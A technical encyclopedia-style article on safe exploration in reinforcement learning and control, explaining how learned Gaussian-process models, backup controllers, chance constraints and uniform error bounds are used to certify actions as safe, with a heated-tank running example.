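# Certifying actions as safe under a learned model before taking them

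## What problem does checking an action in advance solve?

Certifying an action under a learned model is a way to act safely in an environment whose behaviour is partly unknown. The method comes from control engineering and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by trial, error and reward). The agent builds a statistical model of the environment from data and uses it to predict what a proposed action could do. It takes the action only if the prediction meets a safety requirement with high enough probability. A certificate is a proof or statistical bound showing, under stated assumptions, that the prediction meets the requirement with that probability. Most of the work concerns robots, vehicles and industrial plant.

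An agent learns how its environment responds by acting in it, but an action with unknown effects may do damage that no later action can undo. Common exploration rules ignore this danger. Epsilon-greedy picks an action at random some of the time, and R-max treats whatever the agent has not yet tried as if it gave the highest possible reward. Amodei and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that exploring this way does little harm in a video game but may fly a robot helicopter into the ground. The agent also cannot do all its learning in a safe period before it acts. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that while the dynamics are uncertain, so are the consequences of any action, which makes every interaction to some degree an experiment.

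People handle this reasonably well. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes a novice learning to fly a model helicopter, who spins up the blades until the machine barely lifts, puts it down, and repeats this a few times before going a little higher. The novice stays low enough that cutting the power would land the helicopter safely. Each short hop teaches the novice something, and the novice already knows enough to be confident that the helicopter will survive it.

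### States, actions and constraints

Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the system is in a state $x_t$, the agent applies an action $a_t$, and the next state is

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t) + w_t .$$

The function $f$ is the dynamics, which the agent knows only in part or not at all. The term $w_t$ is random noise that differs from step to step. A state-action pair $z = (x, a)$ is a state $x$ together with the action $a$ proposed there. The check applies to the pair, not the action alone, because whether an action is safe depends on the state. For example, full throttle can be safe on an empty road but is dangerous in front of a wall.

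Engineers usually know something about a system's dynamics in advance. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues split the dynamics into a known prior model, such as an idealised physical description, and an unknown error that the agent has to learn from data.

A constraint specifies the states the system must stay in, and often the range of actions it may take. In Koller and colleagues' running example of a self-driving car, the car must stay within its lane, and its acceleration and steering are limited. Satisfying the constraint now is not enough, because a car can be inside its lane but already moving sideways too fast for any steering to keep it there. A safe set is a region of states from which a known controller, called the backup controller, can keep the system within its constraints from then on.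 For the car, the backup controller could be a simple steering rule that holds it steady near the centre of the lane.

Some assumption like a backup controller is unavoidable, even though a known way of being safe is part of what the agent was supposed to find out. Vignola and colleagues write that the problem is ill-posed with no prior knowledge, because nobody can certify any policy (a rule that assigns an action to each state) as safe without structural assumptions on the dynamics. Their own version requires at least one policy that is safe under every dynamics the prior knowledge allows. But an agent that runs the backup controller forever is safe and does nothing else. Checking actions in advance lets the agent leave the region of known safety without giving up the guarantee.

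In a heated tank of liquid, for example, the state is the liquid's temperature and the action is the heater setting for the next interval. The constraint is that the temperature stay below 80 °C, because above that the batch spoils permanently. The tank's response to each setting depends on the insulation, the fill level and the condition of the heating element, and nobody has measured it. The backup controller turns the heater off, and the safe set consists of the temperatures from which doing so is sure to keep the liquid below 80 °C. A tank at 79.9 °C meets the constraint but may be outside the safe set, since an inflow of warm liquid could push it over the limit even with the heater off. The operator wants to run the tank as hot as is safe, but can learn how the higher settings behave only by using them.

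### The loop

The check turns learning and acting into one repeated procedure:

1. A planner, a learning algorithm or a person proposes an action $a$ in the current state $x$.
2. The learned model predicts the next state for the pair $(x, a)$ and gives a measure of how far the prediction may be off.
3. A safety filter compares the range of likely outcomes with the constraint. More demanding filters also test whether the backup controller could still rescue the system afterwards.
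4. If the proposal passes, the system applies it. Otherwise the filter substitutes another action, typically the backup controller's.
5. Sensors record the state that follows.
6. The model absorbs the new data point, and its uncertainty shrinks for that pair and for similar ones.

Suppose the tank has so far run only at low settings. A slightly higher setting is close to those already tried, so the model predicts its effect within a narrow range and the filter allows it. Full power is far from all the data. The model's best guess for it might be well under 80 °C, but the filter would still reject the setting because the range around that guess extends past the limit. Full power may be safe, but the data do not yet rule out danger. A few more readings at intermediate settings may narrow the range enough for the filter to allow full power.

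The filter does not depend on where proposals come from, so it is easy to add to an existing agent. However, Koller and colleagues object that in an earlier filter, which corrected the unsafe actions of a reinforcement learning agent, the agent and the safety mechanism were fundamentally detached from each other. Such an agent may keep steering towards the constraint while the filter keeps pushing it back, making its behaviour oscillating and inefficient. Koller and colleagues' own scheme plans for performance and safety together.

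### Gaussian process regression

Step 2 needs a model that estimates how uncertain each of its predictions is. An ordinary fitted curve is not enough, because it gives a number for full power and a number for a setting the operator has used a hundred times without showing that the first is less certain. Gaussian process regression is the most common choice in the theoretical literature.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Rasmussen and Williams, in the textbook chapter *Regression*, suggest imagining that we draw many random functions from this distribution and discard those that disagree with the observations. The remaining functions are close together near the data and spread out farther away. Their average is the prediction and their spread is the uncertainty. Because the function's values at any finite number of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution,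 two short formulas give the exact result without drawing any functions.

Two ingredients go in. The prior mean $m(z)$ is the best guess before any data. The kernel $k(z, z')$ is the covariance between the function's values at two inputs, and so fixes how much an observation at one of them reveals about the other. A popular kernel, the squared exponential, is

$$k(z, z') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{|z - z'|^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

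where $s^2$ is the prior variance and the length-scale $\ell$ is roughly the distance one must move before the function can change much. For the tank it expresses the expectation that neighbouring heater settings have similar effects.

After $n$ observations $y_1, \dots, y_n$ at inputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the posterior mean and variance at a new input $z$ are

$$\mu_n(z) = m(z) + \mathbf{k}_n(z)^\top (K_n + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1} (\mathbf{y}_n - \mathbf{m}_n),$$

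$$\sigma_n^2(z) = k(z, z) - \mathbf{k}_n(z)^\top (K_n + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{k}_n(z).$$

The vector $\mathbf{y}_n$ lists the observed next states and $\mathbf{m}_n$ lists the prior mean's predictions for them, so $\mathbf{y}_n - \mathbf{m}_n$ lists the prediction errors. The vector $\mathbf{k}_n(z)$ holds the covariances between the new input $z$ and each old one, so errors at close inputs affect the prediction at $z$ strongly and errors at distant ones hardly affect it. The matrix $K_n$ holds the covariances among the old inputs, and its inverse keeps ten nearly identical readings from counting as ten independent ones. The term $\sigma_w^2 I$ adds the noise variance along the diagonal, so the noisier the readings are, the less each one affects the prediction. In the formula for the variance, $k(z,z)$ is the uncertainty before any data, and the subtracted term is how much the data reduce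 it.

With a single observation at $z_1$ and a prior mean of zero, the formulas reduce to

$$\mu_1(z) = \frac{k(z, z_1)}{s^2 + \sigma_w^2}\, y_1, \qquad \sigma_1^2(z) = s^2 - \frac{k(z, z_1)^2}{s^2 + \sigma_w^2}.$$

Far from $z_1$, the kernel is close to zero, so the prediction returns to the prior guess and the variance returns to its initial value $s^2$. At $z_1$, the variance is zero if the readings are noise-free.

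The variance depends only on where the agent has taken readings, not on the observed values $\mathbf{y}_n$. With the kernel and noise level fixed, the agent can therefore calculate how much it would learn from an experiment before running it. When the state has several coordinates, Vignola and colleagues fit a separate Gaussian process to each.

Gaussian processes can learn to predict how real machinery behaves. Rasmussen and Williams report a test on a robot arm with seven joints, which involved predicting the torque at one joint from 21 measurements of position, velocity and acceleration. On an error scale where guessing the average scores about 1, Gaussian process regression scored 0.011, linear regression 0.075 and a physics-based model 0.104. The physics-based model assumed rigid bodies, but the arm was light, flexible and hydraulic. Its parameters were also fitted to a larger data set,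 and fitting them to the same training data might have reduced its error. The time needed for exact Gaussian process computation grows with the cube of the number of observations, so with over 44,000 training points the test had to use an approximation.

All of this assumes that the kernel suits the true dynamics. If it doesn't, the error bars can be narrow and still miss the true values, so knowing how to compute them doesn't settle whether a filter may rely on them.

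### Two kinds of uncertainty

The variance $\sigma_n^2(z)$ describes epistemic uncertainty about $f$, which comes from a lack of data and which more data can reduce. Even an agent that knew $f$ perfectly could not predict the next state exactly, because the noise $w_t$ would still give its prediction a variance of $\sigma_w^2$. For an agent that is still learning $f$, the variance of the prediction is $\sigma_n^2(z) + \sigma_w^2$.

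Repeated trials reduce epistemic uncertainty but not the natural scatter of outcomes. If the operator starts the tank at the same temperature and uses the same setting $N$ times, the epistemic variance at that pair falls to $s^2\sigma_w^2/(N s^2 + \sigma_w^2)$, which is about $\sigma_w^2/N$ for large $N$ and tends to zero. A filter that refuses a setting because of epistemic uncertainty may therefore accept it later, after safer experiments nearby. But if the natural scatter alone takes the tank past 80 °C too often, more data won't help, and the operator needs better equipment or a lower target.

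Where the noise enters also matters. In Vignola and colleagues' formulation, noise disturbs the system itself and can push it over a limit. Koller and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics with noisy observations, so the noise makes what the agent learns less precise but does not disturb the car itself.

### Early history

The idea of a constraint that need hold only with a stated probability comes from the oil business. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, studied the scheduling of heating oil production under uncertain weather and demand, and Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, set out the general approach. A later account by Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, explains the motive. The client, Standard Oil of New Jersey, had a policy of meeting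 all demand, but some possible winters would have exhausted any stock it could hold. The first model treated nature as an opponent in a game, and the analysts found "clairvoyant malevolence" a poor description of the weather. They wanted a rule that would hold almost always. A chance constraint has the form

$$P\left[g(x, b) \ge 0\right] \ge \alpha,$$

where $x$ is the decision, $b$ stands for the random quantities, $g \ge 0$ is the condition to be met and $\alpha$ is the required probability. Their formulation took the distribution of $b$ as known. An agent with a learned model has to estimate the dynamics that determine the probability, and it does so from data that its own actions produce.

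Schneider (1996), in *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, used the uncertainty of the learned model's fit to prevent catastrophic failures during learning, whereas the simplest method of the time planned as if the model were correct. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a function that grades how safe a state is and a backup policy that leads from a critical state back to a safe one. Moldovan and Abbeel later objected that Hans and colleagues judged safety by the best estimate of the dynamics and ignored how uncertain that estimate was.

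In 2012, Moldovan and Abbeel studied safe exploration in Markov decision processes, a standard model in which each action leads to the next state with certain probabilities. Existing exploration algorithms had strong guarantees that assumed ergodicity, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. A helicopter that can crash violates this assumption because no policy returns it to flight after a crash. They called a policy safe at level $\delta$ if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can return home with probability at least $\delta$. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general (no known algorithm solves every case efficiently), so they used a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, in which uncertain transitions carry a penalty.

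They tested the method in simulation on elevation data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, with a rover that could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. Without a safety constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the map's uncertainty by 3,214 units of entropy. With the constraint at 0.98, the reduction was 7,680, and at 0.70 it was 35,975. Some caution helped exploration because a stuck rover can't gather more information. A constraint computed from the average of the plausible maps, with no allowance for uncertainty, did as badly as no constraint.

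The same paper contains an objection to checking state-action pairs. Moldovan and Abbeel give a small example in which two policies start with the same action in the same state, but one is safe and the other is certain to end in a trap. Whether the first action is safe therefore depends on what the agent does next, so a certificate for a single action has to include a commitment about the actions that follow. The backup controller supplies that commitment. A second example shows that the commitment must be specific. If the way home is on the left in half of the plausible worlds and on the right in the other half, the agent can be sure that a way back exists without knowing which direction to take. Turchetta and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, kept the requirement of a way back and combined it with Gaussian processes, so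 that their algorithm tries only state-action pairs already known to be safe.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues included safe exploration in their list of concrete problems in AI safety, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls a commonly cited taxonomy. They noted that engineers usually program the avoidance of each known catastrophe by hand, for example with an override that makes a helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground. This works when there are few possible failures and the designers know them all, but it becomes hard to sustain for an agent that runs a power grid. The alternatives they suggested included using a model to predict whether an action would leave the safe region, and allowing only actions from which a trusted policy could recover, such as a dive that the aircraft can pull out of in time. They also warned that safety checks that rely on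 trained models may fail silently when the world differs enough from the training data.

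## What does a probabilistic safety constraint promise?

Researchers use at least four versions of the requirement that a system be safe "with high enough probability", and a system that meets one can badly fail another. The probability may apply to one step or to the system's whole lifetime, and it may come from noise in the system or from gaps in the data.

### Four versions of the constraint

The loosest version limits an average. A cost function $c(x, a)$ gives each state-action pair a number, higher for worse, and the expected total over $T$ steps must stay below a limit $d$:

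$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(x_t, a_t)\right] \le d .$$

A decision problem with such a limit is usually called a constrained Markov decision process. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the most popular formulations, partly because costs add up over time as rewards do, so the same algorithms can handle both. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. Limiting only the average consumption would be a weak safeguard, because a car whose average consumption just equals its battery's capacity could run out of charge on about half its trips.

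A chance constraint at each step limits the probability of a violation at each moment taken alone. With $\mathcal{X}$ for the set of allowed states, it reads

$$P\left[x_t \in \mathcal{X}\right] \ge 1 - \delta \quad \text{for every } t .$$

A joint chance constraint moves "for every $t$" inside the probability, so that at most a fraction $\delta$ of runs may contain any violation at all:

$$P\left[x_t \in \mathcal{X} \text{ for every } t = 1, \dots, T\right] \ge 1 - \delta .$$

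Koller and colleagues go further and remove the end of the run. With $\mathcal{U}$ for the set of allowed actions, they call a system $\delta$-safe under a controller if, starting from the safe set,

$$P\left[x_t \in \mathcal{X} \text{ and } a_t \in \mathcal{U} \text{ for all } t \in \mathbb{N}\right] \ge 1 - \delta .$$

This guarantee covers the agent's entire learning period and does not weaken however long the system operates. Many algorithms guarantee much less during learning. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that guarantee safety during training from those designed to be safe only once training has converged. Most algorithms based on expected cost are in the second group.

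### Risk per step and risk per run

Suppose the heated tank has a 1% chance of exceeding 80 °C at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of completing 100 steps without a violation is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so about 63% of runs contain at least one. The tank meets the per-step constraint at $\delta = 0.01$ but not the joint constraint at the same $\delta$, which allows violations in at most 1% of runs.

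Without independence, a per-step risk of 1% over 100 steps is consistent with any joint risk from 1% to 100%. If the tank overheats exactly once in every run, at a step picked at random, the risk at each step is 1% but the joint risk is 100%. If the tank overheats at all 100 steps in 1% of runs and never in the rest, the per-step risk and the joint risk are both 1%.

The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, gives a limit that holds whatever the dependence between steps:

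$$P\left[\text{at least one violation}\right] \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} P\left[\text{violation at step } t\right].$$

Keeping the risk at each step below 0.01% keeps the joint risk over 100 steps below 1%. This bound is almost exact for independent steps, since $1 - 0.9999^{100}$ is 0.995%, but it can be far too strict when violations cluster. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) points out that the bound neglects correlations and becomes more conservative as the number of time steps grows. A planner that divides ten seconds into 1,000 steps instead of 100 must cut the permitted risk per step tenfold, although the physical danger is the same. This matters particularly for learned models, because epistemic uncertainty produces strongly correlated errors. The unknown dynamics are the same at every step, so a model that underestimates the heater now will probably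 underestimate it again a minute later.

The planner can divide the total risk unevenly among the steps. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Non-linear Systems with Unknown Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) splits it evenly, while *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) accepts any split that sums to no more than the total. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) compares this to dividing a limited resource and credits the idea to Ono and Williams in 2008. If the tank runs cool for 80 steps with almost no risk and hot for the last 20, the planner can allow nearly 0.05% at each hot step and stay within 1% overall.

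Splitting the allowed risk equally among steps doesn't work for an infinite run, because each step's share would be zero. And if independent noise leaves the same positive risk at every step, however small, a violation is certain to happen eventually. Koller and colleagues can guarantee safety for all time only because they assume deterministic dynamics, so the only randomness is in the measurements. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the model's error bounds hold throughout, and the controller keeps the system safe as long as they do. The only risk is that these bounds fail, so the agent doesn't face a new risk at every step. They chose deterministic dynamics because it is difficult to design a backup controller and a safe set for a system with random transitions.

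A limit on expected cost can guarantee a limit on joint risk, but the converse does not hold. If every violation costs 1, the expected total cost is the expected number of violations, and Wachi and colleagues use the union bound to show that the chance of any violation is at most this number. Limiting the expected number to 0.01 therefore guarantees a joint risk of at most 1%. But the tank that overheats at all 100 steps in 1% of its runs has a joint risk of 1%, while its expected number of violations is 1, a hundred times the limit. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, with a suitable cost function, a constraint on expected cost can imply the joint constraint, but the two are not equivalent.

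A looser limit guarantees very little. A limit of 1 on expected cost permits a cost of 100 in 1% of runs if the other 99% cost nothing. Koller and colleagues object to expected-cost limits because such limits allow arbitrarily large and frequent violations. Averaging over time has a similar weakness. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces chance constraints with their average over the steps of a run, which is easier to optimise. The paper states that meeting this average is necessary for safety but not sufficient. A tank that is certain to overheat at step 50 of 100 and at no other step has an average safety of 99%.

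A filter that checks one state-action pair at a time can still enforce a limit on cumulative cost if the limit has to hold in every run, not just on average. Wachi and colleagues show that such a limit is equivalent to requiring at each step that the next cost not exceed the remaining budget. For the electric car, the remaining charge becomes part of the state, and the filter rejects any stretch of road that would use more than is left.

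### What the probability ranges over

If the dynamics are known, the probability in these formulas is over the process noise and perhaps the starting state. An operator can check it by running the tank many times and counting violations. A learned model adds uncertainty about the dynamics, and there are two ways to express that uncertainty as a probability.

A Bayesian statement treats the dynamics as uncertain and gives a probability conditional on the observed data, such as a 99% probability that the setting is safe given this prior and these readings. A coverage statement treats the dynamics as fixed and the data as random. It means that if someone repeated the whole procedure on the same system with fresh noisy readings, the error bounds would contain the true dynamics in at least $1-\delta$ of the repetitions. The main guarantee of Koller and colleagues is a coverage statement, because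 the unknown part of their dynamics is one fixed function. They mention in passing that their assumption also holds if the system's transitions are random draws from the Gaussian process posterior, which is a Bayesian reading.

A certificate from a procedure with 95% coverage does not mean that today's setting is 95% likely to be safe given today's data. The two kinds of statement are easy to confuse because they can use the same symbols and similar intervals. Suppose each reading of a thermometer is independently either 1 °C too high or 1 °C too low, with equal probability, and an operator takes two readings of a constant temperature. If the readings differ, the operator takes their midpoint as the true temperature. If they agree, the operator subtracts 1 °C. This procedure is right 75% of the time, but the probability that it is right given a particular pair of readings is never 75%. It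 is 100% when the readings differ and, with no other information, 50% when they agree.

The opposite mistake is to read a Bayesian figure as a success rate for one particular machine. Suppose 1 in 100 tanks of a certain make has a fault that causes overheating at high settings and that no reading at a lower setting reveals. After any number of normal readings at lower settings, the probability that a given tank is safe at the high setting is correctly 99%. But a tank with the fault will be wrongly certified every time, however often the readings are repeated. The 99% is an average over tanks, and it is accurate only if the prior has the right share of faulty ones. A coverage guarantee must hold for every tank that its assumptions allow, so a procedure with such a guarantee could certify the high setting here only if its assumptions ruled out the fault. The readings cannot confirm that assumption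 or the prior's share of faulty tanks.

Many guarantees put one probability inside another. Vignola and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the expected total cost stays within $d$ in every episode of learning. The inner expectation averages over starting states and process noise. The outer probability covers both the noisy data and the random sample of possible models that their algorithm plans against, which is why $\delta$ counts twice. Even if the outer event holds, a single episode's total cost can far exceed $d$, and Vignola and colleagues leave constraints on individual steps to future work. Mestres and colleagues guarantee that over $K$ policy updates, each with a failure probability $\bar\delta$, the constraint violation stays within a small margin after every update with probability at least $1 - K\bar\delta$. This bound again comes from the union bound,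 so with 500 updates and a failure probability of 0.01% each, the guarantee holds with probability at least 95%.

If a guarantee holds with probability 95%, and limits the joint risk to 1% when it does hold, the overall chance of a violation can be as high as $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.01$, or about 6%. Quoting only the 1% therefore understates the risk. Process noise and model error also affect groups of machines differently. Process noise affects each tank separately, so a thousand tanks with a 1% risk each would have about ten violations. If all thousand rely on the same learned model and it is wrong, they may all overheat on the same day.

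### Choosing δ

The user has to choose $\delta$, because the theory does not set it. One approach is to weigh gain against loss. If a hotter setting earns an extra €50 per batch and a spoiled batch costs €10,000, the setting is profitable only while the added risk of spoiling a batch is below 0.5%. Another approach is to start from a tolerable failure rate. An operator who runs one batch a day and accepts one spoiled batch in ten years needs a risk of about 0.03% per batch. The unit matters as much as the number, because 0.03% per batch is a very different requirement from 0.03% per control step or per lifetime.

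A smaller $\delta$ lowers performance. With Gaussian errors, going from 1% to 0.01% widens the safety margin from 2.33 to 3.72 standard deviations, and no finite margin achieves certainty. Wachi and colleagues note that formulations requiring safety with probability 1 usually yield lower rewards. Guarantees with a very small $\delta$ also depend on the extreme tails of the model's distribution, where there are hardly any data to test it. Confidence in the estimates is easier to increase. In Mestres and colleagues' bound, reducing the failure probability of an update from 1% to 0.01% takes less than twice as many trial runs.

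A system can fail almost as often as $\delta$ allows, because an optimiser will accept a higher probability of failure if that lowers its expected control cost. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with a probability of at least 60% while using as little actuation as possible. The standard controller saved effort by "giving up" on some deliveries and staying near the start. In one environment, the average control cost was 0.73 for failed runs and 9.21 for successful ones. When Schmid and colleagues minimised the cost of successful runs only, failures occurred mainly as accidents during risky shortcuts, and the average cost of a successful run fell to 7.04. An operator who sets $\delta$ at 40% should expect close to 40% failures if failed runs have a low control cost.

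### How bad a violation is

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation, regardless of how severe the violation is. A tank that peaks at 81 °C spoils a batch, while one that boils over may also injure someone, but a 1% limit on the probability of exceeding 80 °C doesn't distinguish between them. Schmid and colleagues draw a similar contrast between a building that reaches 26 °C instead of 23 °C in summer, which is easy to reverse, and an aircraft that crashes. They argue that trading safety against fuel is meaningless for the aircraft.

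Tail-risk measures answer part of this objection. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction $\delta$ of runs. For a random loss $L$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(L) = \min_q \left\{ q + \frac{1}{\delta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max(L - q, 0)\right] \right\}.$$

The minimum occurs at the value at risk, the threshold that separates the worst fraction $\delta$ of runs from the rest. For the system that costs 100 in 1% of runs and nothing otherwise, the expected cost is 1, but the CVaR is 20 for the worst 5% of runs and 100 for the worst 1%. A limit on CVaR also implies a chance constraint. If the average cost of the worst 1% of runs is at most $\ell$, then at most 1% of runs can cost more than $\ell$.

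CVaR is hard to estimate because it depends on rare events. A thousand simulated runs provide only ten from which to estimate the worst 1%. It also requires a number for how bad each outcome is. If every violation has a loss of 1, every other outcome has a loss of 0, and the chance $p$ of a violation is below $\delta$, the CVaR is $p/\delta$, which contains no more information than $p$. An operator who cannot assign a loss to an injury can instead set separate chance constraints, such as 1% for a spoiled batch and 0.001% for a tank that boils over.

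## When can a learned model's error bounds be trusted?

To certify a heater setting, the operator of the tank needs an interval that contains the tank's true response with a known probability. Readings alone can't supply one. Suppose settings 3, 4 and 5 heated the liquid to 50, 55 and 60 °C. At setting 4.5 the temperature could be 57.5 °C or 200 °C, since a function with a narrow spike at 4.5 fits the data as well as a straight line does. More readings narrow the gaps where a spike could be but don't eliminate them, so ruling out a spike requires an assumption about how abruptly the response can change with the setting.

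The kernel of a Gaussian process expresses such an assumption. However, the model's 99% limit, 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, is a Bayesian figure and concerns one input at one time. A filter needs a bound for the one system it controls. The bound must hold at every input at once, because a planner that searches thousands of settings for the best permitted one tends to pick settings where the model is too optimistic. It must also hold at all times, because the agent chooses each experiment in light of earlier readings. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, therefore look for a scaling factor $\beta_n$ such that

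$$P\left[\,|\mu_n(z) - f(z)| \le \beta_n\, \sigma_n(z) \text{ for all } z \text{ and all } n\,\right] \ge 1 - \delta .$$

This is a coverage statement. A model that satisfies it is calibrated, and the functions that stay within the band are the plausible dynamics.

### The norm of a function

The usual assumption limits the size of $f$ in a space of functions that the kernel generates, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). For the squared exponential kernel, $k(\cdot, z_i)$ is a bump centred at $z_i$. The space contains all weighted sums of such bumps, $f(z) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(z, z_i)$, together with the limits of such sums. The norm of a finite sum is

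$$\|f\|_k = \sqrt{\sum_i \sum_j \alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(z_i, z_j)} .$$

With a prior variance of 1, a single bump of height 3 has norm 3. Sharp changes increase the norm far more than height does. A function that equals 1 at two points a seventh of a length-scale apart can have a norm of about 1, but one that drops from 1 to −1 over the same distance has a norm of at least 14, because only large bumps of opposite sign can produce so steep a drop. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes the norm, for kernels that depend only on the distance between inputs, as a generalised energy that penalises rapid oscillation.

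The assumption is that the difference between the true dynamics $f$ and the prior mean $m$ belongs to this space and has norm at most a known number $B$. Vignola and colleagues suggest taking the prior mean from a simulator or an earlier data set, so that $B$ measures how wrong the simulator can be. A known $B$ limits the error before any data arrive, since $|f(z) - m(z)| \le B\sqrt{k(z,z)}$. If the prior standard deviation of the tank's response is 5 °C at every setting and $B = 2$, the response is always within 10 °C of the prior mean.

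### The bound and its terms

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, derived the standard value of $\beta$ for an agent that chooses repeatedly among actions with unknown rewards. In the form that Vignola and colleagues give for dynamics with $d_x$ state coordinates, it is

$$\beta = B + \sqrt{2\left(\gamma + 1 + \ln\frac{d_x}{\delta}\right)} .$$

The first term, $B$, covers the error that would remain even if the readings were exact, because $f$ can vary between them. The square root covers noise. Inside it, $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the bound fails anywhere at any time, and $d_x$ appears because each coordinate has its own Gaussian process and the union bound divides $\delta$ among them. The 1 comes from a technical adjustment in Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof.

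The remaining term, $\gamma$, is the maximum information gain. The information gain of a set of readings is the amount by which they reduce uncertainty about $f$, and $\gamma$ is the largest gain that any $N$ readings could give:

$$\gamma_N = \max_{|G| \le N} \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \det\left(I + \sigma_w^{-2} K_G\right),$$

where $K_G$ holds the covariances among the inputs in the set $G$. Suppose the prior standard deviation is ten times the noise. One reading then gains 2.3 units. A hundred readings at the same setting gain 4.6, since most of them repeat what the first few showed. A hundred readings at settings so different that none carries information about another would gain 231. The information gain therefore measures roughly how many separate features of $f$ the model has to estimate, and each of them gives noise another chance to mislead it. With a smooth kernel and a limited range of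 inputs, most settings resemble others, so $\gamma$ grows slowly. Vignola and colleagues' guarantee of finite learning time requires $\gamma^3$ to grow more slowly than $N$. Linear and squared exponential kernels meet this condition, as do the smoother members of the Matérn family, whose functions can be rougher.

For $B = 2$, $\gamma = 10$, $d_x = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$,

$$\beta = 2 + \sqrt{2\,(10 + 1 + 4.6)} \approx 7.6 .$$

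This multiplier is more than three times the one-sided Gaussian quantile of 2.33. If the model predicts 75 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the quantile gives an upper limit of 77.3 °C and the filter allows the setting. The uniform bound gives 82.6 °C, and the filter rejects the setting until more data bring the standard deviation below 0.66 °C. Raising the confidence level by cutting $\delta$ to 0.0001 increases $\beta$ only to 8.4, whereas doubling $\gamma$ increases it to 9.2 and doubling $B$ to 9.6.

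### Where β comes from

The posterior mean is a weighted combination of readings, and each reading is a true value plus noise. Writing $\mathbf{f}_n$ for the true values at the observed inputs and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_n$ for the noise, and taking a prior mean of zero, the error splits into two parts:

$$|f(z) - \mu_n(z)| \le \left|f(z) - \mathbf{k}_n(z)^\top (K_n + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1} \mathbf{f}_n\right| + \left|\mathbf{k}_n(z)^\top (K_n + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1} \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_n\right| .$$

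The first part is at most $B\sigma_n(z)$. The second is at most $\sigma_n(z)\sqrt{Q_n}$, where

$$Q_n = \frac{1}{\sigma_w^2}\, \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_n^\top K_n (K_n + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1} \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_n .$$

$Q_n$ is a single random number that does not depend on the input $z$. Bounding it therefore bounds the error at every input at once, with no need for a grid or a union bound over inputs.

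To limit $Q_n$ at all times, imagine a gambler who starts with one coin and places fair bets on the noise in each reading. The chance that the gambler ever holds $1/\delta$ coins is at most $\delta$, however long the game lasts and however the agent uses past results to choose its next experiment. One betting strategy, which averages over functions drawn from the Gaussian process, leaves the gambler with $e^{Q_n/2} / \sqrt{\det(I + \sigma_w^{-2}K_n)}$ coins after $n$ readings. So with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

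$$Q_n \le \ln\det\left(I + \sigma_w^{-2} K_n\right) + 2 \ln\frac{1}{\delta} \quad \text{for all } n .$$

Statisticians call this a self-normalised inequality. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) describes it as controlling how a random process grows after rescaling it by its own variance.

The logarithm of the determinant is twice the information gain of the readings the agent actually took. Replacing it with its largest possible value, $2\gamma$, leads to Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula. Keeping it gives a smaller, data-dependent factor, which Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, use:

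$$\beta_n = B + \sqrt{\ln\det\left(I + \sigma_w^{-2} K_n\right) + 2\ln\frac{d_x}{\delta}} .$$

If the readings in the worked case gained 4 units out of a possible 10, this version gives 6.1 instead of 7.6. Its value depends on where the agent has taken readings, so nobody can use it to predict how long learning will take. A filter can still use it, because a filter only needs the value at the moment of the check, when the data exist.

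Fiedler and colleagues tested a bound of this kind in 2021. They generated 50 random functions of norm 2 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 50 points from each. The band contained the whole function every time. With the squared exponential kernel, $\beta$ rose only from 4.20 to 4.88 as $\delta$ fell from 0.1 to 0.0001. These values are too small because the 2021 formula omits a noise-level factor that their 2024 restatement includes. With that factor, $\beta$ for $\delta = 0.01$ would be at least 5.5, not 4.45.

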